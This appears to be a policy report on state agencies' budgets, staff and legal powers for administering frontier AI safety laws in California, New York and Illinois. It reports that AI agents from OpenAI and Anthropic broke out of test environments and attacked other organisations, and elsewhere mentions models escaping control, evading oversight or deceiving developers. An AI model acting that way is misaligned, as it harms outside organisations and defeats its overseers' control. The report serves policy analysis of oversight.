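# US State Agencies' Capacity to Administer Frontier AI Safety Laws

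## What the laws require and which agencies receive it

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models, the largest general-purpose AI systems. The laws require developers to write down how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, publish most of what they write, and report serious incidents to a state agency. Developers don't need the state's permission to release a model. How well the laws work depends partly on the agencies involved. These are the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) in New York, an emergency-management agency in Illinois, and the attorney general in each state, who brings cases on the state's behalf.

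The first of these laws was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (ISACo, *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California has such a law in force during 2026.

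### Which models and companies the laws cover

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are examples. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model once its training has taken more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes count toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. New York and Illinois use the same figure. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 on AI had earlier set the same threshold for its own reporting rules, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

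A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large ones owe the state a safety framework and risk summaries. In all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

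The laws cover only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, defamation and lost jobs. The agencies' subject is therefore narrow, but it is hard for a state office to staff because few people know much about both AI evaluation and, say, biological weapons.

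### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" and accept clearer legal liability for harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (2025), his main objection was that the bill singled out models for their size, regardless of the risk they posed.

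After the veto, Newsom set up a group of academics and policy researchers to propose something better. PYMNTS summarised the group's draft in March 2025 in *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Report on Foundation Model Regulation* (2025). The draft recommended transparency rules, third-party risk assessments and whistleblower protection, and warned that transparency is necessary but does not produce accountability on its own. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rebuilding SB 53 around the group's "trust, but verify" approach.

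The Legislature then removed much of the verification from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes. The Legislature dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Assessments of the risk from a company's internal use of its own models, which an earlier version would have made public, became confidential summaries for Cal OES. The committee's staff called the result "a very light-touch approach".

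These cuts leave the agencies with fewer companies to deal with and no auditors to supervise. But nobody outside a California developer now has a statutory duty to check what the developer says about itself, so any checking will have to come from the state or from volunteers.

Training compute is still the test of which models count, despite Newsom's complaint about size. SB 53 responds to the complaint by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

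### The four documents

The frontier AI framework is the longest-lived of the documents. In it a large frontier developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and SB 53 lists ten subjects that it has to cover:

- how it draws on national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- the mitigations it applies when a model does
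- how it reviews those assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- when and how it updates the framework
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens
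- how it handles risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them.

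The company sets its own thresholds and mitigations, but it must comply with whatever it has published, and a failure to do so is itself a violation. Because there is no official standard for judging a framework, anyone overseeing the company has to work out what it promised and then find out whether it kept those promises. The second step usually requires information that is not in the framework.

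Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than its release. Every report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the long technical document that many developers already publish alongside a model. In Illinois, the summaries must also be machine-readable.

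Companies may redact both published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

An incident report can be very short. On the form that each state must set up, the filer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether the incident arose from internal use of a model. The laws list only a few kinds of qualifying event, and most involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. Members of the public can file reports too.

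The last document is the internal-use risk summary, which exists because developers use their most capable models inside the company before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. A large frontier developer sends the state a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from that use. The statutes don't specify the summary's contents, length or format. It is due every three months by default. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, but in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to the change.

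### Where each document goes

In California, developers must publish the framework and the transparency report on their own websites but need not submit them to the state. Only incident reports and internal-use risk summaries go to Cal OES. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers a portal for those two kinds of submission under the heading of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the office's cybersecurity unit.

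The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, gives most duties to "the Agency", which it defines as the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single body (IEMA-OHS in the table below). Developers must send incident reports to both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general, both must review them, and only the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) accurately describes IEMA-OHS as administering the law "in consultation with the attorney general", but this understates the attorney general's role.

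The table sets out the duties in the three statutes, as AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly print them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier AI framework | On the developer's website. No agency receives it or has to read it. | On the developer's website. No agency receives it or has to read it; the DFS office may consider requiring a copy. | On the developer's website from 1 January 2028. No agency receives it or has to read it; a private auditor checks compliance every year. |
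| Transparency report | On the developer's website by the model's release. No agency receives it or has to read it. | Same as California | Same as California, with the same private audit from 2028 |
| Incident report | To Cal OES within 15 days of discovery. Cal OES must review it. | To the DFS office within 72 hours of establishing, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred. The DFS office must review it. | To IEMA-OHS and the attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident occurred. Both must review it. |
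| Internal-use risk summary | To Cal OES every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets. No duty to review it. | To the DFS office every three months, or on an agreed schedule. No duty to review it. | To IEMA-OHS every three months, or on an agreed schedule. No duty to review it. |
| Enforcement of all four, against large frontier developers only | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
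| Yearly report to governor and legislature | Cal OES, from 1 January 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed | DFS office, from 1 January 2028, on incidents, model safety and changes to the law | IEMA-OHS with the attorney general, by 1 January 2029, on the same subjects as New York |

In addition to the ordinary incident deadline, all three states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority may be a police force or another public safety agency, and need not be the office that takes the ordinary reports.

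New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the agency naming their owners and contact people, and to pay a share of the agency's costs. In Illinois, IEMA-OHS and the attorney general receive redacted copies of auditors' reports. In California, employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, who must publish a yearly summary of those reports starting in 2027.

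The Illinois transparency-report duty has no start date of its own, so on a plain reading it begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a year, large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This probably makes little practical difference, since California already requires a framework from the same companies.

### Who has to read them

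No agency in any of the three states has a statutory duty to read a frontier AI framework or a transparency report. Agencies "shall review" only the incident reports that developers file, and "may review" incident reports from the public. California's Department of Technology must look at "recent evidence and developments" before it recommends new definitions. A diligent official would presumably read a few frameworks for that purpose, but is not required to. New York comes closest to creating such a duty, because the DFS office is authorized to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. Illinois in effect leaves the reading to private auditors.

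A published framework can be useful even if nobody in government has to read it. Journalists, academics, rival companies and a developer's own staff can all compare the framework with what the company does, and they don't need a state budget to do it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, argues with some merit that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

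All three states exempt internal-use risk summaries from their public records laws, and California requires Cal OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. If nobody at Cal OES reads a summary, nobody outside the company does. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries, and the yearly report to the Legislature need not cover them. New York's act, by contrast, expressly lets the DFS office share them with other government bodies. SB 53 also explicitly requires Cal OES to read incident reports, but not the summaries. Cal OES might read the summaries anyway, but an office short of time will tend to do first what the statute requires.

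A large frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue. Enforcement therefore also depends on someone knowing what the framework contains and noticing the breach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. For verification, the statute provides mainly a duty to review incident reports and a right to sue. It leaves agencies to decide what to do between those two steps, within what they can afford.

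In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require independent verification of frameworks, CalMatters reported. The recommendations he released in November include licensed auditors and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, down from the current 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These proposals would need legislation.

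### What capacity means

An agency's capacity to use what it receives has four parts: money, staff, technical knowledge and legal powers.

Money means what the legislature appropriates plus any fees the agency can charge the companies. SB 53 contains no such fee, so California's agencies depend on the state budget. Staff means people at work, but state budgets count positions, which are authorised full-time posts. A position can stay vacant for a long time and still appear in the budget, so the budget can overstate an agency's staff.

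Technical knowledge is the hardest of the four to measure from outside. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored below the company's threshold for assistance with biological weapons. To judge that claim, a reader has to know how such tests work, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and whether the threshold was sensible. A lawyer or an emergency planner can confirm that the report includes the claim, but deciding whether to believe it takes someone who has done this kind of testing. The companies filing the reports are competing to hire the same people.

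Legal powers determine whether an agency that is unsatisfied with a document can ask questions, demand the underlying assessment, make rules, impose a penalty or take the company to court. These powers differ widely between states. SB 53 lets Cal OES write regulations only on which federal reporting rules can stand in for California's, and it does not authorise the office to demand the full assessment behind a summary. New York's DFS office can make rules to implement all of that state's act.

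An agency needs funding, legal authority and technical expertise, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. With enough money, an agency can hire a contractor who knows how to test a frontier model, but paying the contractor does not give them the right to see the developer's results. Broad legal powers are of little use if nobody at the agency knows what to ask for. The tasks also differ in what they require. A careful official with a spreadsheet can count incident reports for a yearly summary, but even a fully funded state office may be unable to tell from a four-item form whether a model really deceived its developer.

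## Money and posts in California

A California law can give an agency new work without funding it. The money comes later through the state budget process, which takes most of a year.

The funding process starts while a bill is still pending. An appropriations committee asks the affected departments what the bill would cost them and publishes their estimates, so that members know the cost before they vote. These estimates are not binding. Once the bill is law, each department drafts a budget change proposal, which is a request for a specific sum and number of positions. The governor decides which proposals to include in the budget he sends to the Legislature in January, and budget subcommittees in both houses review them in the spring. In June the Legislature and the governor agree on a Budget Act for the fiscal year that begins on 1 July.

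SB 53 took effect halfway through a fiscal year, and none of the budget requests for it covers the months before July 2026. The agencies presumably used existing staff and money for any work they did under the law in that first half-year.

### From the estimate to the Budget Act

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 20 August 2025, estimates that the bill would cost the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, about $1.1 million in 2025-26 and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and for eight positions in the department's Consumer Protection Section for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department told the committee that it could carry out the bill only with new funding.

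The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 5 March, lists Governor Newsom's requests for Cal OES and the Department of Justice. He requested two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES, and eight positions for the Department of Justice, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. Neither request was due to be presented at the hearing, and the committee's staff recommended leaving both open for a later decision. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* then marked both "Approve as Budgeted".

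The final deal, which legislative leaders and Newsom announced on 26 June, contains the same figures. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), published the next day, lists the SB 53 money for each agency. The committee's *SB 111* (2026) explains that the Legislature used a second bill to write the deal into the Budget Act. Newsom signed the budget on 29 June, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs historic balanced state budget* (2026). He could have struck out individual items when he signed, but he had proposed these sums himself and had just agreed to them again.

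| | Estimate, August 2025 | Governor's proposal for 2026-27 | Final deal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | None | 2 positions; $618,000 a year | Same as proposed |
| Department of Justice | 8 positions; $1.1 million in 2025-26, then $2 million a year | 8 positions; $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year | Same as proposed |
| Department of Technology | None | 1 position; $360,000 once for temporary staff and consultants | Same as proposed |

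That makes eleven positions and about $3.2 million for the first year, plus the pay of the one permanent employee at the Department of Technology.

The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents came to light over the summer, after Newsom had signed the budget. The Legislature could have responded with more money, since further budget bills might have followed in the last days of the session in August, according to the floor report. The main public summary of the budget, *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, would not show such an addition. It came out on 26 August but covers legislative action only to the end of June. The June figures therefore reflect what California thought the work needed before the attacks came to light.

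### The transfer to Cal OES

The August 2025 estimate was for a version of SB 53 that gave nearly all of the state's work to the attorney general. He would have run the incident reporting system, reviewed developers' reports, published a yearly summary and sued companies that broke the law. He would also have received audit summaries and had the power to make rules, but the Legislature later cut both provisions.

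By 5 September, amendments had moved incident reporting to Cal OES and the question of definitions to the Department of Technology. Bennett's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that Assembly members received for the floor vote, describes these changes in its summary. But its cost section repeats the August estimate, which lists the reporting system among the Department of Justice's expenses. It also prints a statement from the bill's author in which developers would still report to the attorney general. The analysis gives no figure for either agency that had just gained duties, and does not indicate whether anyone had yet asked what the new system would cost at Cal OES.

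Budget staff noticed the gap six months later. In the March agenda, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review compared each request with the estimate made while the bill was pending. Of the three new laws that Cal OES had to carry out, only SB 53 had a request that did not match its estimate. The administration explained that late amendments had kept the office's costs out of the analysis. Staff found the Department of Justice's requests "roughly consistent" with the estimates, but they should probably have been lower, because the department had since lost a good part of the work. It was still asking for the same eight positions, at a slightly higher cost.

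The estimate does not divide the eight positions by task, so nobody outside the department can tell exactly how much of the work it lost. It lists the purposes of the money: setting up reporting mechanisms, reviewing incident reports, conducting investigations, publishing reports and enforcing the law. Cal OES now sets up the reporting mechanism for critical safety incidents, reviews the incident reports and writes the yearly report on them. The attorney general still handles investigations and lawsuits, and has to summarise what employees of AI companies report to him. The department already had a whistleblower hotline for those employees, as the Assembly Committee on Appropriations noted in August. Of the original eight positions, the IT specialists probably have the least work left.

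Eight positions can still be defended, because suing a company with more than $500 million in revenue can occupy several lawyers for years. In the same March agenda, the department asked for three positions to pursue illegal online gambling. It expected those three people, with outside consultants, to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. By that measure, eight people are a reasonable enforcement team.

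Cal OES has the weaker half of the split. Its two positions have to cover both submission channels, the review of every incident report from a developer, the security of the confidential risk summaries and the yearly report to the Legislature. Two people may be able to handle the volume, since five large developers on the default schedule would send twenty summaries a year. But judging whether the summaries are right takes far more time than reading them, and a different kind of employee. The Assembly Budget Committee describes the budget item as money for setting up the two channels and notes that the yearly report is due, but it does not mention reviewing the submissions.

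The Department of Justice's analysts and consultants could review incident reports that Cal OES passes on, but the law's sharing provision doesn't cover the internal-use risk summaries, which need expert review the most. The August estimate included consultants for the Department of Justice, but the description of Cal OES's funding mentions none. On balance, the eight-to-two split fits the July 2025 version of the bill better than the law that passed. A consultant budget for Cal OES would have closed some of the gap without changing the number of positions.

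### How the sums compare

Newsom's January proposal included 1,914 positions and $3 billion for Cal OES. SB 53 accounts for about one in a thousand of those positions and one in five thousand of those dollars. The $3 billion overstates what the office could spare, because $2.4 billion goes to the programme that handles grants and disaster funding, and the federal government supplies $2.2 billion of the total. The state's General Fund, the main account for tax revenue, provides $484 million.

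Newsom's requests for other new laws on the same agenda give a better sense of scale. He asked for three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. He also asked for two positions to write a "playbook" for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, with $717,000 in the first year and $463,000 in the second. The final deal funds both at those amounts and adds $750,000 for Cal OES to track misinformation and plan for contingencies around the November 2026 election.

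Cal OES gets slightly more for pets in evacuations than for catastrophic risk from AI. The difference makes some sense, because the pets law requires working with local governments all over California, while SB 53 involves only a few companies. But it also shows that the state's budget officials budgeted for SB 53 as a modest planning or paperwork duty, like those the office takes on every year. The playbook money may help, because it goes to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, where Cal OES also runs the SB 53 portal. Two more people working on AI in that unit would double the number, but the playbook's funding covers only two years.

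SB 53 got more positions at the Department of Justice than any other new law for which the March agenda gives a number. A law on disclosing AI-generated content got four, one on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits got three, and one on warning labels for social media got two. The department as a whole had 6,093 positions in the January proposal, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) counted as 11 fewer than the year before.

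All of the SB 53 money comes from the General Fund, which is unusual for a law that regulates one industry. In a comment on firearms fees in the same agenda, the Legislative Analyst noted that California typically charges an industry enough to cover the full cost of licensing it, regulating it and enforcing the laws that apply to it. New York charges AI developers this way. SB 53 has no such fee, so its eleven positions compete for money every year with health care, schools and prisons.

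Penalties could in theory pay for some of the work. The state already uses a fund of consumer-protection penalties to pay for several of the attorney general's other new duties, including those under the law on AI-generated content. But the state has also borrowed $280 million from that fund to support its general budget. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review expected the fund's balance to fall from $216 million at the end of 2024-25 to $1.9 million in 2026-27, which would leave little for a new enforcement programme.

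The budget describes the Cal OES and Justice money as "ongoing", so it continues into later years unless the state cuts it. The state could do so, since the Assembly Budget Committee put the operating deficit for 2029-30 at $8.4 billion even after this year's savings. The final deal also rejected a plan to eliminate 356 vacant positions in various departments. Those positions drew on special funds and were unrelated to AI, but the plan shows that an office that is slow to hire risks having its vacant positions targeted for savings.

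### The Next Generation 9-1-1 project

Lawmakers have doubted Cal OES's handling of technical work for reasons unrelated to AI. Its Next Generation 9-1-1 project is meant to replace California's emergency-call network, which uses technology from the 1980s, with a digital one that locates callers more accurately and carries photos and text messages. Cal OES first asked for money for the project in the 2018-19 budget and expected to finish by 2022, at a cost of $132 million over five years and $40 million a year to operate.

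It now expects to finish in 2030. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million since 2019, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. About $379 million of that paid for monthly charges for running the service, so the total isn't directly comparable with the original $132 million. All of California's roughly 450 dispatch centres used the new system for location and text information, but only 23 had begun to move their voice calls to it, and none had finished.

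The pandemic caused the first delays, and the project's design caused the later ones. The design split the state into four regions with separate contracts and added a statewide backup. Cal OES paused the project in late 2024 after reports of outages and lost or misrouted calls. A year later, it concluded that problems were too hard to resolve among four vendors and decided to move to a single statewide system.

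The Legislative Analyst objected to how Cal OES had reached this decision. Cal OES had not explained whether the failures were technical or managerial, which alternatives it had considered, or what they would cost, and it had no cost estimate for its new plan. The analyst recommended that the Legislature tell Cal OES to stop work on the statewide approach until it answered these questions. The project also received little oversight because the state classes it as telecommunications, which exempts it from the Department of Technology's usual checks on IT projects. The committee's staff added that earlier updates from Cal OES had left out or understated serious problems.

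In June the Legislature approved another $141.9 million, with conditions. The deal requires Cal OES to report every quarter and provides up to $8.4 million for project oversight and independent verification, $2 million for an outside technical evaluation and $1 million for an audit. Those three items could cost $11.4 million, about eighteen times what the office gets each year for SB 53.

None of this is strong evidence about how Cal OES will handle AI, because the work is different. The 9-1-1 project involves network engineering, large contracts and hundreds of dispatch centres that must keep answering calls throughout. Administering SB 53 takes a secure web portal and a few people with good judgement, and a different part of the office is responsible for it.

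The criticism of the 9-1-1 updates also applies to AI incident reporting. Lawmakers will learn how incident reporting is going mainly from a yearly report that Cal OES writes about its own work, and most of the underlying documents are confidential. Dispatchers and journalists could see that 9-1-1 calls were going astray without relying on the updates, but hardly anyone outside Cal OES could tell if it left an AI incident report unread.

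### The Department of Technology and CalCompute

The administration interprets the Department of Technology's duty to give yearly advice on SB 53's definitions broadly, according to an agenda for 23 April from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). The department is to review the definitions, assess the technical and social risks of frontier models to California, track federal and international standards, and consult continuously with academics, civil society, industry and government. The risk assessments appear to go well beyond the recommendations on definitions that the statute requires.

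The only permanent position for this work is one Information Technology Manager II, whom the administration describes as the main liaison with Cal OES, the attorney general and the Government Operations Agency, which oversees several of the state's administrative departments. This is a coordinating role, so temporary staff and consultants will do most of the technical work. The department has $360,000 to hire them, but only for 2026-27, and the report is due every year. Unless a later budget renews the funding, the manager will have much less help with the second report than with the first.

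The timing is also tight, because the first report is due on 1 January 2027, six months after the money became available. In the same agenda, the department plans to advertise jobs on a new procurement team by August, fill them between September and January, and reach full capacity in April 2027. An SB 53 manager hired on that schedule could arrive after the first report was due. Agencies can start sooner. The Government Operations Agency, for example, began advertising positions for an unrelated education office before the Legislature approved them. The administration told the committee that the Department of Technology would meet the January deadline, after staff asked about a typing error in its proposal that gave the date as June 2027.

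The Government Operations Agency has the separate task of convening a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that academics and start-ups would use for AI research. CalCompute would have no direct part in overseeing developers. The agency told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations in August 2025 that the planning would cost $2.5 million, mostly for contract workers because the deadline was close, but it could not break the figure down.

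The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the Legislature funds them, so without an appropriation the agency has no duty to carry them out. The Assembly Budget Committee (2026) listed four items for the agency at a hearing on 28 April, including an update on the state's own use of AI, but CalCompute was not among them. The final budget deal could still include money for it. Even if the money arrived in July, the consortium would have only half a year to produce the plan due on 1 January 2027.

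### SB 69, the larger programme that did not pass

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations considered SB 69, by Senator Jerry McNerney, on the same day as SB 53. SB 69 would have given the state much more capacity by requiring the attorney general to build a permanent programme of AI expertise. The bill's text, *Artificial intelligence program* (California Legislature, 2025), calls for a designated team or office, legal and technical staff who understand machine learning, and joint work with universities, civil rights groups and other state agencies. The attorney general would have published a yearly report on the programme from July 2027, with recommendations for further oversight.

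The Department of Justice estimated that it would need 28 positions, costing $3.8 million in 2025-26 and $7 million in each later year, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The positions would have been spread across the department, including its public rights and criminal law divisions. Their work would have ranged from civil rights to automated decisions, so only some of their time would have gone to frontier models. The department also expected to pay outside consultants to advise and continually train its AI staff, which suggests that it did not think it could hire all the expertise it needed.

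Two policy committees passed SB 69 by votes of 14 to 0 and 12 to 0, but the appropriations committee held it back on 29 August 2025, and it went no further that year. The official record gives no reason. Cost is the obvious guess, because the committee's job is to weigh costs and SB 69 would have cost more than three times as much each year as the department's share of SB 53.

SB 53 passed the same committee with one vote against. California therefore funded lawyers and analysts to enforce one AI law but rejected SB 69, the general programme from which they could have learned about AI. SB 69 would not have placed any staff at Cal OES, which had no role in SB 53 at the time. Amendments gave Cal OES a role a week later, after SB 69 had been rejected.

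## Setting up New York's oversight office

New York is setting up an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks, insurers and virtual currency companies in the state. The office can make rules, and frontier AI developers will pay its costs. California instead divided its frontier AI work among existing agencies and paid for it out of general tax revenue.

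The RAISE Act, as the New York Legislature originally passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to send their safety protocols to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and to the attorney general. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

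New Yorkers call this kind of deal a chapter amendment. The governor signs the original bill, and the Legislature then passes a second one with the changes she wanted. No rule requires legislators to keep their side, but none have gone back on such a deal, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), which estimates that Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way. The text from the New York State Senate shows that the second bill repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The homeland security division lost its role before the law took effect.

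### What the office can do

The act creates the office without naming it, as the law firm Davis Polk noted. The name comes from a separate plan, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which Hochul proposed in January 2026 to coordinate the state's laws on online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing and AI chatbots, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT is now the DFS office that administers the RAISE Act. It will "first focus" on large frontier developers, according to a July press release from Hochul's office, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. Staff hired for frontier AI may therefore have to divide their time later, as the office takes on the other subjects.

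An office within DFS would normally answer to the department's Superintendent. But Kaitlin Asrow, then Acting Superintendent, described DIGIT to legislators as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). Her description leaves unclear how far DIGIT can draw on the department's examiners, lawyers and cybersecurity staff. This will matter a good deal while DIGIT has few of its own.

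The office's broadest power is to make rules. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it can adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the act, and these could include extra reporting or publication duties, such as requiring developers to supply more information after a critical safety incident. Unlike Cal OES, the office can therefore require a fuller account without going back to the Legislature if the short incident form proves inadequate. The New York office probably could not make developers seek approval before releasing a model, because the act has no approval system for a rule to implement.

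New York agencies must ordinarily publish a proposed rule in the State Register and take comments for 60 days before adopting it. To have an ordinary rule in force when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the office would have had to propose it by about the start of November 2026. An agency can adopt an emergency rule faster, but it expires within months unless the agency renews it or completes the normal process.

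A large frontier developer must register with the office by filing a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, even if only part of that activity takes place there. The statement gives the company's business names, its main address and New York offices, its points of contact, and its significant owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

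The office uses the statement to identify which companies it oversees, whom to call when something goes wrong, and whom to bill. The statement doesn't cover how the company tests its models or whether they are safe. DFS must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Anyone can compare that list with the companies known to train the largest models, so a missing name would be one of the few failures outsiders could spot.

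From January 2028 the office also owes the governor and the Legislature a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

The office has narrow enforcement powers of its own. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. It can also recover unpaid fees. The attorney general has to sue over any safety violation, such as concealing an incident.

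### Why a financial regulator

Officials have given little public explanation for the choice of DFS. They said that it builds on what the department already had, according to the local news article *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The part of Hochul's memorandum that DWT quotes is about vague obligations, not which agency should receive the documents. The most likely reasons are the duties that the amendments added. An office that keeps a register, writes rules, holds hearings and bills companies for its costs resembles a financial regulator much more than an emergency agency, which mainly prepares for and coordinates responses to disasters and attacks.

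DFS has built up staff in a technical field before. Asrow ran its oversight of virtual currency companies before she led the department, and she told legislators that the team had tripled in size under her, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. She was defending her own record at a budget hearing, and head count does not measure the quality of supervision. Virtual currency is still a fair precedent, because it was a new industry whose companies could outbid the state for people who understood the technology, and DFS hired some of them.

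DFS also has relevant experience in cybersecurity, where DWT describes it as having been at the forefront of regulation for almost a decade. Its cybersecurity rule requires financial companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets, so its staff already have experience with hurried first reports and how to follow them up. The rule also overlaps with frontier AI frameworks, which must explain how a developer protects unreleased model weights. DFS staff can judge much of that explanation using what they already know about access controls and intrusion.

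Funding is another point in favour of DFS. The department already charges the banks and insurers it supervises for the cost of that supervision, so it has the accounting systems to do the same with AI developers.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulation to share confidential frontier AI reports securely. Another advantage of a financial regulator is that it is well placed to arrange this. Sharing would help all three states, since each will receive confidential documents from the same few companies.

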